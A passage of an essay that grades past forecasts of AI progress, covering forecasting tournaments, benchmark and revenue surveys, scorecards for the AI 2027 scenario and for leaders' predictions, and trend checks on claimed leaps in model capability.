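Both groups were too cautious, especially the superforecasters. Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four outcomes by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios between 2 and 4 in the experts' favour. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four outcomes followed from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3.

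Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that the tournament also asked about climate technology, and the doubt about new technology that hurt superforecasters on AI helped them on those questions. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median expert expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also came closer on the cost of green hydrogen, though both groups expected it to be much cheaper than it was.

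Individual participants in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. The tournament therefore gives little support to the idea that experienced forecasters improve on trend extrapolation by adding their own judgment.

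### The institute's continuing panel

In 2025 the institute began a three-year panel that questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, chosen in 2000, that each carry a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over the period, that 60 percent chance is about 6 percent a year, or 7 percent by September 2026, when OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

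The panel at least thought success by 2040 was more likely than not. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers whose median date for such a result was about 2054. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, and a long record of failed proofs encourages this kind of mistake.

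Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored about 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He blames two mistakes for his low forecast. He had averaged a slow long-run trend with a faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He had also thought of progress in percentage points, although early in a benchmark's life a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

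In April and May 2026, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast AI's time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, the record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

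These forecasts were low even by the old trend. Time horizons at a 50 percent success rate had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, the 80 percent time horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to almost four hours by the end of December.

The panel's wording needs care, because some questions have no external answer. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its founding report after readers pointed out that it had misreported one such question, which asked panelists to predict what the panel itself would later think. Answers to the 2026 survey's question about AGI are likewise forecasts of expert opinion as well as of technology. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the likely year if they do.

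### Benchmarks, revenue and harm in 2025

AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters on where several AI-related measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most came through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

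| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
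| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents' forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact. The institute's panel answered months later, with more information and an extra year for AI to improve, yet most of its members expected a lower score. But enthusiasts have an advantage in any year when AI improves quickly, and the respondents' optimism led them to forecast too high a score on SWE-bench. OpenAI also helped them by announcing a FrontierMath score of about 24 percent while the survey was open. Before that announcement, the median forecast was far too low.

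The forecasters' worst quantitative error was in forecasting revenue. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. An end-of-year figure would have been about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Measured as a ratio, roughly half of the error therefore came from the outdated starting figure and the rest from unexpectedly fast growth.

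Some participants also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80 percent of the time. The ranges for the five benchmarks contained it 81 percent of the time on average, but only 58 percent of the ranges for revenue did.

Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI's capabilities and about its effects on the world. They greatly overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue. Todd reports that most of the institute's panelists also underestimated adoption, expecting AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7 percent. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. In Steinhardt's first contest, AI fell short of forecasts on the benchmark for robustness to deliberate attack, which matters more in use than in a demonstration.

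Forecasts of harm are harder to score. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. But three questions are very few, and a rating reflects the company's judgment of a danger, which may include deliberate caution, rather than the number of people harmed.

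### Forecasts for 2026

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the 2026 survey. The survey closed to new forecasts on January 25 and covers the year to December, so final scores are not yet available. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published separate forecasts in January 2026 and has already marked some of them wrong.

Cotra forecast METR's 50 percent time horizon by extrapolating the trend and making a small adjustment. The record stood at about five hours, and just under two doublings would bring it to a little under 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that she raised this to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster than the long-run one. By early March the forecast looked clearly too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that her prediction that AI would not get a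 paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed by summer, though on inspection the case was more ambiguous than she first thought.

Cotra had considered the possibility that progress was speeding up, and still allowed too little for it. Todd made much the same mistake.

### Dates that came and went

Forecasts of human-level AI have a long record of predicting it too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already failed.

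Forecasts that keep putting AGI 20 years away as time passes contain little information about AI. This pattern is a good reason to ignore a bare claim that AGI is 20 years away, but it is weak evidence that AGI is further off, because the same forecasters would also say 20 years when that was correct.

AI researchers did better on narrower questions. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed these estimates after ChatGPT's release and judged them "just right" as a whole.

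Company leaders have missed several recent deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
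- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90 percent of code

The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had considered the least likely of the four outcomes in the table above.

The ledger covers only the most prominent claims, so its one success in five is not a base rate for leaders' claims in general. Its verdicts also depend on wording. Coding agents were already a substantial business by the autumn of 2025, so the verdict on Altman's claim depends on what "join the workforce" means. The yearly State of AI Report (2026) offers a more ordinary set of predictions. It has graded 69 of its own since 2018, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Its editors choose both the questions and the grades.

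Amodei's prediction about AI coding missed its date but was not far wrong about the direction. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), this had not happened by September. Todd found that company leaders were usually too optimistic, but only a little, so he reads their "six months" as six to 18. This is a small reference class forecast based on the leaders' earlier promises, and it would have been more accurate than either believing or dismissing them.

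Sceptics also give dates. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters, meaning that its benchmark could no longer statistically distinguish the two. De Neufville, a forecaster, had doubted a year earlier that language models were the right tool for forecasting.

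### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario gives many figures for specific dates, so people can grade it long before the end of 2027.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario and found that progress overall was about 65 percent as fast. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered a weaker indicator of how capable AI has become. Giving every prediction equal weight raises the mean to 75 percent.

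Some predictions were much further off than the average. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

A pace converts directly into a new date:

new date = publication date + (months allowed in the scenario) / pace

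In the scenario, full coding automation arrives 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after 33 months. At 65 percent of that pace, coding automation would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would take 51 months, until mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power to delay both somewhat further.

Their later gradings are more favourable. A July 2026 update to Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading put the pace at about 75 percent, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of this rise may be because they dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which progress had been slow. But revenue did accelerate. Todd notes that the scenario predicted $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic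 had about $65 billion.

The scenario was least accurate on politics and public opinion. In it, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of this. Their largest error was about how much attention the public would give AI, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of that attention.

Outside reviewers have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, found that after six months progress was about one month behind the scenario, or roughly 83 percent of the predicted pace. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's older prediction of AGI by 2027. It finds three major claims on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one wrong, which was that open models would fade.

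Progress at about 75 percent of the predicted pace is impressive for a scenario that many readers found fantastic, but the grades so far cover only its least unusual part. The later chapters depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and someone who thinks that speed-up will never come would also expect steady progress up to that point.

In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder. He moved his personal median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model that he could not identify, and he now thinks 2030 was the better answer. He based the adjustment on how often such models leave something out, not on anything specific to coding.

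### Checking a claimed leap against the trend

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. A trend check asks how much sooner the model reached its score than past progress would have implied:

months ahead = 12 × (score − score expected from the trend) / yearly rise in the score

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026. It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Someone who treated "hacking ability" as one skill would have had to accept or reject the whole claim, although the evidence supported only the part about exploiting flaws.

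Estimates by Anthropic's staff of how much AI speeds up their coding imply a similar lead. The estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues track the speed-up minus one, which rose from 0.25 to 3 and so doubled about every two months. They thought this rate misleading, because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend. When they treated the model as if it had arrived on schedule, the doubling time became 3.5 months. At that rate the same rise would have taken about 12.5 months instead of seven, which puts Mythos five or six months early. An analyst who fits a growth rate to data ending on an unusually good model, without correcting for it, will forecast far too much growth.

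The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it is useful for checking claims about general ability. Its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. The size of that leap depends on what it is compared with.

| Claude Fable 5.2's score compared with | Gap | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
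|---|---|---|
| The previous record, 169 | 5 points | About 4 |
| A trend from 161 in mid-August 2026 | About 10 points | About 8 |

The last row uses the same starting value as Lifland and colleagues' August model. That value is a single reading, so a line fitted to all the earlier records could give a somewhat different lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new score within days, which makes it less likely that the score was a measurement fluke.

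Both models were therefore several months ahead of the trend, which is much less than the word "leap" might suggest. The trend check measures how surprising a model is, not how dangerous it is, and a lead of several months can still matter. If companies need six months to repair their software before attackers get a new ability, a model that arrives seven months early uses up all of that time.

### Did the superforecasters know enough?

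Some AI researchers argue that superforecasters' views on AI deserve almost no weight. They point to the repeated underestimates, and say the superforecasters they have met know little about the technology and rely on observations such as how rarely new inventions have caused extinctions, without engaging with the reasons AI might differ. One former Metaculus employee recalls that superforecasters had hardly any awareness of those reasons and little interest in them.

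The 2022 tournament offers some evidence that knowledge of AI improves forecasts about it. In the first round, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at just 55 percent. Google's 50.3 percent result appeared at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks they may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard the news. Either way, the superforecasters were missing a fact about AI that skill with probabilities could not replace. People who work on AI full-time also did well in the 2025 survey, where AI Futures Project staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

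But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, since experts underestimated AI too. The 1,000 researchers who expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem around 2054 were all publishing in the field. Superforecasters have also revised their views more than experts have. In the panel's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. For AGI, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

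Defenders of superforecasters reply that long-range questions about AI also depend on regulation, economics and how quickly people adopt new tools, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. They also object to judging long-range accuracy from questions that closed within a few years. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, makes a similar point about claims that AI now matches superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the questions resolved so far are short-range and the longer ones are still pending.

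In the institute's data, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so identifying the best short-range forecasters would not help anyone decide whether to worry more or less. Their records therefore give little support to either the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk or the experts' higher ones.

More of the tournament's questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by that year that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 to 1; otherwise it will only slightly favour the superforecasters.
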